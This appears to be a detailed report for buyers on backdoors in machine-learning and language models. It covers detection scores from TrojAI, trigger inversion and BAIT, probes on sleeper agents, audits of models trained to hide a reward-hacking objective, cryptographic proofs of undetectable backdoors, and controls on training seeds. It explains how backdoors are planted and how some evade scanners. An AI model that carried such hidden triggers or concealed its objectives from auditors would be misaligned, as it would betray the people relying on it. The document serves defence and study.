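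Another difficulty is that two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their neurons listed in a different order, so the same position in the two files means different things. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits. But when developers had tuned all the models from a shared starting point, the positions already matched, and sorting discarded useful information. In one such set of image models, it reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

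Reese and colleagues found tuned models much easier to check when the original model was available, because a detector could examine just the differences. If the agency's vendor tuned a published base model, the agency should get a copy of that base model. Comparing the two will help find changes made during tuning, but it won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the backdoor will be in both.

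Weight analysis is fast and needs no test inputs. Its main weakness is that it works less well on larger models, where a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to the weights. It also produces only a score, so an agency that rejected a model on this basis could not show the vendor a trigger or a bad answer.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion does produce a candidate trigger. The inspector picks a behaviour the attacker might want, such as reading every sign as a speed limit, and searches for a small change to the input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, the classifier check mentioned earlier, set the pattern for many of these methods. In its standard form, it solves

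minimise over m and d: (1/n) Σ L(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·d), t) + λ·‖m‖₁.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x₁ to xₙ are clean images, f is the model and t is the suspected target class.
- m is a mask that says how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- d is the pattern that replaces those pixels.
- L is a loss that is small when the model gives the answer t.
- ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

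The first part of the formula rewards changes that force the answer t, and the second rewards changes that cover little of the image. The inspector starts with a random mask and pattern. With access to the weights, the inspector can calculate which slight adjustment to each pixel would improve the result, make those adjustments, and repeat the process many times.

The inspector then has to decide whether the result is abnormal, because any image classifier will change its answer if enough of the picture changes. For example, if the inspector must alter around 500 pixels to move other signs into most classes, but only 30 to move them into the speed-limit class, someone may have planted a shortcut to that class.

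Searching for every possible target is slow. A trigger might affect only one type of sign, so a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of original and target classes to consider. One team cut scanning time by 62% to 99%, compared with two older methods, by running each search for a few steps and then spending more time on the most promising ones. Models that find several objects in one picture were even harder to scan. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for each model, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A new scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

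Text needs a different approach because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI methods, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these gradually until a few likely trigger words stand out, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 on a collection of 3,839 models.

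Attackers can prepare for this kind of search. One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, to change how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger, because the search uses those responses to find the trigger. GRASP evaded inversion methods without making the backdoor less effective.

### What the scores show

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models. The best AUCs they report for each method in several rounds are mixed:

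| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
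| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Small differences in this table mean little because the results come from different teams' experiments. The trigger-inversion score for game-playing agents also overstates that method's performance, because the winning technique measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's actions and never reconstructed a trigger.

The most informative comparison is between the two object-detection rounds. In August 2022 the testers used one dataset and two model designs, so the published models used to train a classifier closely resembled the hidden ones. In February 2023 they used several datasets and more designs. The score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion, which depends less on examples, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

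The testers also looked directly for overfitting, where a detector learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of the general signs of a backdoor. They took detectors from three rounds held in 2020 and 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. Many did much worse outside their own round, even though all three rounds concerned image classification. One team's detectors did become more general with each round. In the last of these rounds, three of the team's early submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones, but its next submission narrowed the gap.

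Those experiments covered a tiny fraction of the cases a detector could encounter in practice. In the last of the three image rounds, the testers' settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which they were able to analyse around 300. A buyer should therefore ask a scanner's supplier for results on models of the same design and size as the one it is buying, with kinds of backdoor that the scanner's developers had not seen. If the supplier has only an average score across many tasks, the scanner's performance on the buyer's model is largely unknown.

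### Natural trojans

Inspectors can also find a working trigger that nobody planted. Models learn shortcuts from their training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most pictures of cows include grass. An attacker who discovers a strong shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. The programme called these weaknesses natural trojans.

They caused many false alarms, particularly in an early image round. In response, one team developed a test called Ex-Ray. Suppose an inspector has found a pattern that makes a model read a "yield" sign as a "stop" sign:

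1. Find the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Swapping their activity between a yield sign and a stop sign should also swap the model's answers.
2. Do the same for ordinary yield signs and yield signs with the suspicious pattern.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap heavily, the pattern is probably imitating a real feature of stop signs. If they don't, the model may be responding to something that has nothing to do with stop signs.

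Adding this test improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner and the models. But the test is based only on resemblance, so it could miss a trigger that an attacker chose to look like a natural feature of the target class. It could also mistake an irrelevant clue in an honest developer's data, such as the surgical ink in the skin cancer images, for a planted trigger.

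Weak triggers are especially hard to classify. ODSCAN found that the patterns recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because those models responded reliably only to the exact trigger. Clean models also had patterns that worked more than 50% of the time. A recovered pattern with a 60% success rate could therefore be either an inexact copy of a planted trigger or a natural weakness of the model.

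Real products may have more of these weaknesses than TrojAI's models did. The testers trained their models to resist misleading inputs and excluded some for low accuracy, because detectors otherwise flagged ordinary mistakes as backdoors. This made the test fairer, but a vendor may not have taken the same precautions. A detector could then raise more false alarms on the vendor's model than it did in TrojAI.

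A strong natural trojan is still a reason for the agency to reject the model or demand a repair, since an attacker can exploit it regardless of where it came from. But it isn't good evidence of tampering, so the agency would need other evidence, such as poisoned training examples or a log of an unauthorised change, to accuse the vendor or one of its staff.

### Language models with a fixed response

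Searching for triggers in a language model is much harder because the model accepts so many inputs and can do so many things. The most successful TrojAI method, BAIT, avoids this problem by searching for the response instead of the trigger.

Suppose an attacker has trained the agency's model to write "Approve this application without further review" after a secret phrase. If an inspector gives a clean model an ordinary request and starts the answer with "Approve", many next words will be plausible. The backdoored model has learned the sentence as a fixed sequence, so it will tend to give high probability to "this", then "application", and so on, even without the secret phrase. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the tokens that follow across a range of ordinary requests. It needs next-token probabilities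 but not the weights, so it can also work through a vendor's servers if the vendor provides those probabilities.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Some of the backdoors needed two triggers at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this design because a model developer's own tests are unlikely to include both triggers. BAIT can still find such a backdoor because it doesn't need either trigger.

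In TrojAI's first language-model round, BAIT and another team's method, which looked for sequences the model had memorised, both had a perfect AUC of 1.00. Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The test's design helps reconcile these statements. The round had only 12 hidden models, and the testers had trained the backdoored ones to repeat exact phrases. When the testers gave such a model the first word of a trigger, it would often supply the rest.

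The testers then made a less obvious backdoor. When triggered, the model answered the question correctly, then advertised an invented product related to the question. It could write advertisements that were not in its training data. Because the wording changed each time, a method like BAIT had no single sentence to recover. A secret loyalty would be even harder to detect, because its effect might be a slightly more favourable summary of one company's conduct.

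Microsoft's 2026 scanner also works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response. An agency that holds the weights could sensibly use it to look for simple backdoors, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the model has no political bias or secret loyalty.

### Looking at what a model is doing

Some researchers have looked for signs of bad intentions in a model's internal activity, regardless of what it writes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers did this with the sleeper agents that had kept their backdoors through safety training. They used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. They recorded the activity when the model answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then used the difference to set the weights.

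The simple probe distinguished the sleeper agents' harmful responses from their normal ones with an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers built it without information about the triggers. But the probe measures the model's activity as it responds to a particular input, so it detects the backdoor only when the trigger is present. An agency could use a probe to monitor a model in use, but would learn little by running it on files without the trigger before acceptance. The researchers also created the sleeper agents by training them on clear examples of bad behaviour, and a model that acquired a hidden aim in some other way might not represent it as distinctly.

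In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective.

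This suggests that an agency should ask for more than chat access to a model. The exercise doesn't show that inspecting the weights alone would have been enough, because the successful teams also searched the training data, which described the scoring errors. All the teams investigated the same model, with no clean model for comparison, so the exercise can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who is certain that something is wrong will also keep looking for longer than one who is checking one ordinary product after another.

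AuditBench provides more variety than a single model can. Sheshadri and colleagues made some behaviours subtle and others obvious, and varied how they planted them and how they trained the models not to confess. Their investigator agent found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from artificial documents than from demonstrations. Stronger training against confession also made the audits harder. Marks and colleagues planted their model's objective partly with artificial documents, so the teams that audited it may have had one of the easier cases.

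The investigator agent's most effective tools only wrote varied prompts, which any customer could do, so access to the weights doesn't always give an auditor the best chance of finding a hidden behaviour. Access does let the auditor try additional methods, and an agency could reasonably use these alongside prompting. The models in AuditBench all have a planted behaviour, though, so an agency would also need to try its auditing tools on ordinary models to learn how often they raise false alarms.

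### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because compromised models are probably rare. Write s for the share of compromised models that the detector flags, f for the share of clean models that it flags by mistake, and p for the share of all models that are compromised. The chance that a flagged model really is compromised is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

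Suppose the detector flags 90% of compromised models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 is compromised. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Compromised | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. In TrojAI, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct, because about half the models had backdoors, leaving far fewer clean models to flag by mistake.

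Nobody knows what share of models are compromised, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The chance of compromise would be higher for a model from a supplier already caught tampering. If the agency thought the chance was one in 20 before the scan, an alarm would raise it to about 49%.

A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 24% of the models that both flag will be compromised. With a third such detector, the figure rises to about 85% of the models that all three flag. In practice the mistakes will not be independent, because a strong natural trojan could set off all three. The agency would gain more from a very different kind of check, such as comparing the weights with the original base model or searching the training data for the suspected trigger.

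Reducing false alarms also helps. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of clean models, about 47% of its alarms would be correct. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, its developer would need to test it on about 3,000 clean models and get no false alarms. TrojAI's three language-model datasets contained 194 models in total. If about half were clean, getting no false alarms on those would show only that the rate was below about 3%.

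A clean scan lowers the agency's estimate of the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This improvement is useful, but the new estimate assumes that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors the agency is likely to face. If an attacker has designed a backdoor to avoid this detector, the scan could miss it every time, and the agency would learn almost nothing about that attacker from a clean result.

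### Repairing a suspicious model

An alarm leaves the agency with an expensive product that may be harmless. It might prefer a repair to a replacement, and TrojAI ran separate rounds to see how well repairs worked. The testers scored each one by its fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

Here A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates, and C₀ and C₁ the model's scores on ordinary work, before and after the repair. A perfect repair scores 1. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% but reduces ordinary accuracy from 90% to 72%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

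One team got the best results for image models by building a second network that compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected anything abnormal. Triggers then worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96% or more. The team trained this network on 288 image models, half of them with known backdoors, so a buyer with an unfamiliar kind of model would have trouble copying the method.

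Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time on the models it repaired. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40%, the lowest of any team, but its repaired models scored 25% on MMLU, which is what random guessing would score on this four-choice test of general knowledge.

Reese and colleagues point out that repairing a model that never had a backdoor makes it worse for no benefit. About 98% of the models flagged by the detector in the example would fall into this group. The agency should therefore investigate an alarm before it agrees to a repair. If the scan produced a candidate trigger, staff can add it to a few hundred ordinary files and see whether the summaries change. If it produced only a score, the agency can ask the vendor for the original base model and the tuning data, and try to find out what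 caused the alarm.

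## What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors, but a better detector might have found them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and some kinds of examination, a backdoor could escape every detector, including those nobody has invented yet. Their proofs also point to the choice of random numbers used in training, which buyers rarely think to control.

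### Undetectability as a game

The usual definition of undetectability uses a game between a trainer and an examiner. The trainer secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the trainer follows the agreed training process, and on tails, a second process that plants a backdoor and produces a secret key for activating it. The examiner knows how both processes work but doesn't have the key. After studying the finished model, the examiner must say which process produced it. A random guess is right half the time, and a backdoor is undetectable if no examiner can do noticeably better.

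The strength of this claim depends on the examiner's computing power and on whether the examiner has only black-box access or a full white-box description of the model, including its weights. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no examiner with a realistic amount of computing power can detect it. It is statistically undetectable if even an examiner with unlimited computing power cannot detect it, because the two processes produce nearly the same distribution of models.

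The statistical version has a simple measure. Let S be the set of models that an examiner would call backdoored. Write B(S) for the chance that the dishonest process produces a model in S, and H(S) for the chance that the honest process does. Each process is equally likely, so the examiner's chance of being right is

½ × B(S) + ½ × (1 − H(S)) = ½ + ½ × (B(S) − H(S)).

The total variation distance between the two processes is the largest value of B(S) − H(S) over all sets S. If it is 0.05, no examiner can be right more than 0.5 + 0.05/2 = 52.5% of the time, whatever their method or computing power.

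This limit is an average over many models. A test that identified 5% of backdoored models with certainty, never flagged an honestly trained one and gave no information about the rest would also be right 52.5% of the time. A dishonest trainer might therefore still risk being caught.

### A backdoor that works like a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan.

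The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for any message, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones.

The dishonest company treats part of each loan application as a message, m, and another part as a space for a signature, z. It adds a signature check alongside the honest model, h:

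- If z is a valid signature of m, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.
- Otherwise, the model gives the answer h(m, z), exactly as the honest model would.

The proof that black-box tests cannot find this backdoor shows that an examiner who could find it would also enable someone to forge the company's signature. A forger who has only the verification key can build the backdoored model, because the model checks signatures but never creates them. The forger gives the model to the examiner and records every input the examiner tries. The honest and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so an examiner who can tell them apart must have submitted one. The forger finds it by checking each recorded input with the verification key. Therefore, if forging signatures is infeasible, so is detecting the backdoor with black-box tests.

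The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, the method works for any classifier.

A signature backdoor is much harder for a tester to find than a trigger made of three arbitrary tokens, which someone with enough money could eventually find by trying every combination. An agency that uses a model only through the vendor's servers can never rule out a signature backdoor by testing. Even if the agency caught several files that had activated the backdoor, it could not use them to make another file that would.

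An agency that holds the model's files is better placed to find such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the model, although they showed that a small neural network could perform it. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in slight changes to the pixels. Their signature check is a separate block beside the network, so an inspector with the files could look for it.

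Tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Most tuning methods use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. A buyer would notice if tuning had no effect, but most natural versions of the signature check resist gradient descent in the same way, so a buyer cannot assume that tuning will damage the check.

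### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To fool a white-box examiner, the trainer has to hide the backdoor in something that honest trainers also choose freely. Random starting weights allow this, because two honest runs with different seeds produce different models. If training involved no randomness, an examiner with the same data could repeat the run and compare the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues used this freedom to hide a backdoor in a simple type of network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and leaves them alone, then trains only the final layer. For an input x, the network computes

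sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a list of random weights, each bᵢ is a random number and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The symbol gᵢ·x means that the network multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret list of numbers k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding half a turn to a cosine reverses its sign, so if the attacker adds k to any input, nearly every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. An examiner who could tell these weights from honestly drawn ones could also solve certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers.

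The trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm that the buyer specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers afterwards doesn't help the buyer, because they look random.

This backdoor gives its owner less of an advantage than it first appears to. The attacker adds the same k every time, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to learn the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to mislead the same network.

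### A stronger result for deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some deep networks even from a white-box examiner with unlimited computing power. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, A, with m rows and n columns. The numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve), m is much smaller than n, and training never changes them.
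- The later layers roughly preserve distances. Inputs to these layers that are close together must give outputs that are close together, and inputs that are far apart must give outputs that are far apart, within fixed limits.
- The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of A at random from those whose product with z is almost zero. Everything else in the training is honest. When the attacker later adds z to an input x, the first layer computes

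A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers as before, so the attacker can give the network two different inputs and get nearly the same output. In a system that compares images, for example, the attacker could alter a picture without changing how the system classifies it. Unlike the signature backdoor, however, this one doesn't let the attacker choose the output.

An honest table also has lists like z that nearly cancel every row. With 100 columns there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists of +1s and −1s, and a few will nearly cancel all ten rows by luck. The dishonest trainer gets such a list easily by choosing it before making the table. For someone who starts with the table, finding one is as hard as the lattice problems used in cryptography. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every list, but finding it would not prove that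 anyone had planted it.

The dishonest process does leave a slight trace, because it favours tables with more of these lists. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of lists varies little from one table to another, and that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

Õ(√(m/n)).

The Õ means the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows that the distance shrinks as n grows relative to m but doesn't give an exact figure for a particular network. The later training cannot increase the distance, because it applies the same honest procedure to whichever table it receives. An auditor could therefore check all the data and every training step and still have no better chance of finding the backdoor.

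The bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The examiner squares every number in the table and adds up the squares. In an honest table the total is about mn. In a backdoored one it is lower by about m, because the rows have almost no component in the direction of z. With 100 rows and 10,000 columns, the average totals are 1,000,000 and 999,900, but chance typically moves the total by about 1,400 either way. By a normal approximation, this test would be right about 51.4% of the time.

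The same small difference is easier to detect across many models. If one trainer supplied 1,000 such networks, either all honestly trained or all backdoored with separate keys, an examiner who combined the totals would judge correctly about 87% of the time. A national testing body might therefore catch a trainer who regularly inserts backdoors, even though no single buyer could.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried their method on a network that compares small pictures of clothing. Its first layer had 784 columns and 256 rows, so m was not much smaller than n. They did not calculate the distance for this network, but by the same approximation the sum-of-squares test would be right about 58% of the time. The demonstration shows that the backdoor works in practice, but not that an examiner would fail to detect it in this network.

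In a separate test on tables with 100 columns and 10 rows, the product of the table and the planted list had a size of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best result from three search methods was 0.03. The planted product was too small for the statistical proof to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only impractically slow tests could detect such a backdoor, but they have not proved it.

### What this means for current models

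Language models do not meet these conditions. Developers normally train the first layer along with the others, which would change a planted table. The later layers don't preserve distances, since many different internal states can lead a model to produce the same word. No theorem discussed so far shows that a vendor could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone who has its weights.

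Two papers from 2024 come closer. Kalavasis and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for some language models using obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can work out what it does. But as Bogdanov and colleagues note, the method is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs. A buyer could refuse to accept such a model. Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a language model. Nobody without the key can feasibly trigger it, even with the weights, but an inspector might still notice that something is there.

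Researchers have got further with image classifiers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues trained every layer of two common designs, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, in the usual way. Any network that can distinguish two classes has some direction in its internal activity that separates them. After training, the researchers slightly strengthened one such direction, then designed a change to the input that pushed images along it from one class into the other.

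The attack usually succeeded and barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. The researchers tried five defences, including Neural Cleanse and a method that removes inactive neurons, then retrains the network. None disabled the backdoor without making the model useless.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an examiner could not detect the change. They also assume that the buyer has no clean copy of the model. Only the output layer's weights differ from the original, so a buyer who could compare the two files would see the change immediately. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) offer a proof for image classifiers that someone else has already trained. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the researchers have added random noise, rather than with the original. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor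 why it had added noise to a finished model.

| Backdoor | What the examiner can see | Examiner's computing power | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Realistic | Any classifier | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Everything | Realistic | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Proved, if certain lattice problems are hard |
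| Bogdanov and colleagues | Everything | Unlimited | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Proved, with a small remaining chance of detection |
| Eggen and colleagues | Everything except a clean copy | Realistic | Two common types of image classifier | Conjectured |

### Why poisoned labels are different

All these attackers controlled the training or the finished weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the answers that training teaches the model to give. The attacker labels examples according to a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and does not otherwise tamper with the training.

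Kaneko's main argument takes one step. Let S be the labelled examples, Train(S) the model that results from training on them, and B(M, x) a check that equals 1 if model M shows the backdoor behaviour on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Now define

r(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This function indicates whether x is a trigger, and it is learned entirely from labelled examples. If the attacker has successfully installed the backdoor, the model must have learned the attacker's rule in training. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn it too. If the attacker's backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy should be about as accurate.

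Conversely, an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Nobody can learn to recognise valid signatures from signed and unsigned messages alone, so an attacker cannot plant the signature backdoor this way. Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

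This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender needs full access to the model and enough labelled examples of triggers, which an unsuspecting buyer does not have. Trigger inversion can sometimes supply them, but Kaneko found that this takes more examples as the rule becomes more complex. Repeating the attacker's training could also be very expensive if the attacker poisoned a large model's pretraining data.

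The result is more useful after an incident. Suppose the agency discovers that its model has mishandled several hundred files and can tell which ones contained the trigger. The agency could use those files to learn the rule and block new triggers, instead of blocking each known phrase while the attacker invents others.

Kaneko's result also suggests that someone who can only supply wrongly labelled examples cannot install a cryptographic backdoor. An insider can, by changing the code, the weights or the random numbers, and so can a developer of base models. The result does not cover attackers who also design the poisoned inputs around a secret rule, so it doesn't rule out every cryptographic attack through data.

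### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last digit, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random digit, say 5, and asks the program for three simpler results:

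1. 3 + 5, which gives 8.
2. 4 − 5, which gives 9, because the program counts backwards from 0 to 9.
3. 8 + 9, which gives 7.

The random digit cancels out. All three answers are right at once about 61% of the time (0.85³). A user who repeats this with 101 random digits and takes the most common result will therefore be right about 99% of the time, without needing to know which inputs are faulty.

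A backdoored model is similar if it works well on average and fails only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the buyer runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer from the results. The attacker cannot have corrupted many of these results without lowering the model's average accuracy, which the buyer can measure.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this method works when the correct answer is close to a linear function, such as a score that adds up weighted facts about a case. For each suspicious input, the method picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the correct answer, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions. The random inputs must be chosen so that each by itself looks like an ordinary case. The number of questions put to the model does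 not grow with the number of facts, and the buyer needs no labelled data.

However, the method can greatly magnify the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version, a buyer who wants a score based on 50 facts to be within 10 points of the correct answer needs a model that is usually accurate to within 0.01 points. A refined version reduces this problem if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Another method produces a complete clean model when the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a shallow decision tree. This method uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then remeasures their effects on the buyer's own data.

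These guarantees rest on three conditions:

- The correct answers must be close to one of the simple patterns that the proofs cover.
- The buyer must know how ordinary inputs are distributed.
- The model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled cases.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker designed the model, but only if the attacker does not control what the correct answers are and those answers follow the assumed pattern. An agency might be able to use this approach for a simple scoring tool, but not for summaries of case files, because nobody knows a formula that connects the right summary of one file with the right summaries of random others.

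A more familiar defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that this can neutralise a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can use larger changes. The attacker can also corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen target, so averaging over nearby inputs repeats the corrupted answer. The 2024 methods avoid this by querying the model across the whole range of inputs.

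### Controlling the random numbers

The 2022 and 2026 proofs show that, for some networks, a vendor can plant a backdoor by controlling nothing but the random numbers. A buyer that lets the vendor choose them may therefore receive a backdoored network, even if the buyer controls the data, staff and training code.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies in their 2022 paper. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the vendor can prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties can generate them together. To generate them together, the agency and the vendor could each pick a secret number and exchange hashes of their choices, so that neither can change its number later. They then reveal the numbers and add them to get the training seed. If at least one of them chose at random, the seed is random too. The secret numbers must be long enough that neither side can work out the other's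 number from its hash by trying every possibility.

The vendor should also have to use a standard public method to turn the seed into starting weights. A dishonest vendor could then not write planted numbers directly into the first layer. It would need a seed that happened to produce them, and the joint procedure prevents it from searching for one. The agency could easily regenerate the starting weights itself.

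The contract also has to cover abandoned runs, because a vendor that can restart training with a new seed whenever it likes regains some choice over the seed. If there is a good reason to train several versions, such as to pick the one with the least stereotyping, all the seeds should come from the joint procedure, and the vendor should report every run, including those it discarded.

These measures work best when the agency specifies the whole training process and the vendor only supplies the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a buyer who also relies on the vendor's expertise, as most do, because the vendor then chooses the network's design and the training method. If the vendor starts from another company's base model, that company chose its random numbers before the agency signed a contract. A fair seed also doesn't stop anyone from editing the weights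 later. Unless the random layer stays fixed, the agency cannot see the starting weights in the finished model, so it also needs evidence that the vendor trained the model from them.

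## How a buyer can check that the agreed process was followed

A jointly chosen random seed, approved data, vetted staff and an agreed base model protect the agency only if the vendor used them. The evidence a vendor can offer ranges from its own description of the process to a mathematical proof. This table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What someone checks | Whom the agency must trust | Cost | What a perfect result leaves open |
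|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents | Whether the description is complete and plausible | The vendor | A few days of reading | Whether the description is true |
| Contract terms | Usually nothing until a problem appears | The vendor, to know about problems and report them | Legal work and a higher price | Faults that nobody notices |
| Outside audit | Records, systems and staff | The auditor | Often tens of thousands of dollars or more | Anything the auditor did not look at |
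| Signed records | Whether each file matches a recorded step | Whoever controls the signing keys | Little, once the vendor has set it up | Steps that the system did not record |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a computer loaded | The chip maker and whoever guards the computer | Recent hardware and some loss of speed | Whether that software is sound |
| Repeating the training | Whether the same inputs give the same weights | Whoever repeats it, and their tools | About as much as the first run | Whether the inputs were sound |
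| Cryptographic proof | Whether the weights follow from the declared inputs | The proof software and its mathematical assumptions | Often many times the cost of training | Whether the inputs were sound |

### What US agencies must ask for

US federal agencies already have to collect vendor documents when they buy language models. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out the rules as director of the White House budget office. His memorandum, known as M-26-04, implements an executive order that requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

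- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

The agency could not learn from any of these who could change the training data or whether the delivered weights came from the run described in the card. An agency may also ask for more detailed disclosures, some of which are closer to what it needs. These include system prompts, the vendor's bias tests and methods, training done outside the United States, changes made to comply with foreign rules, and any tuning or filters that a reseller added.

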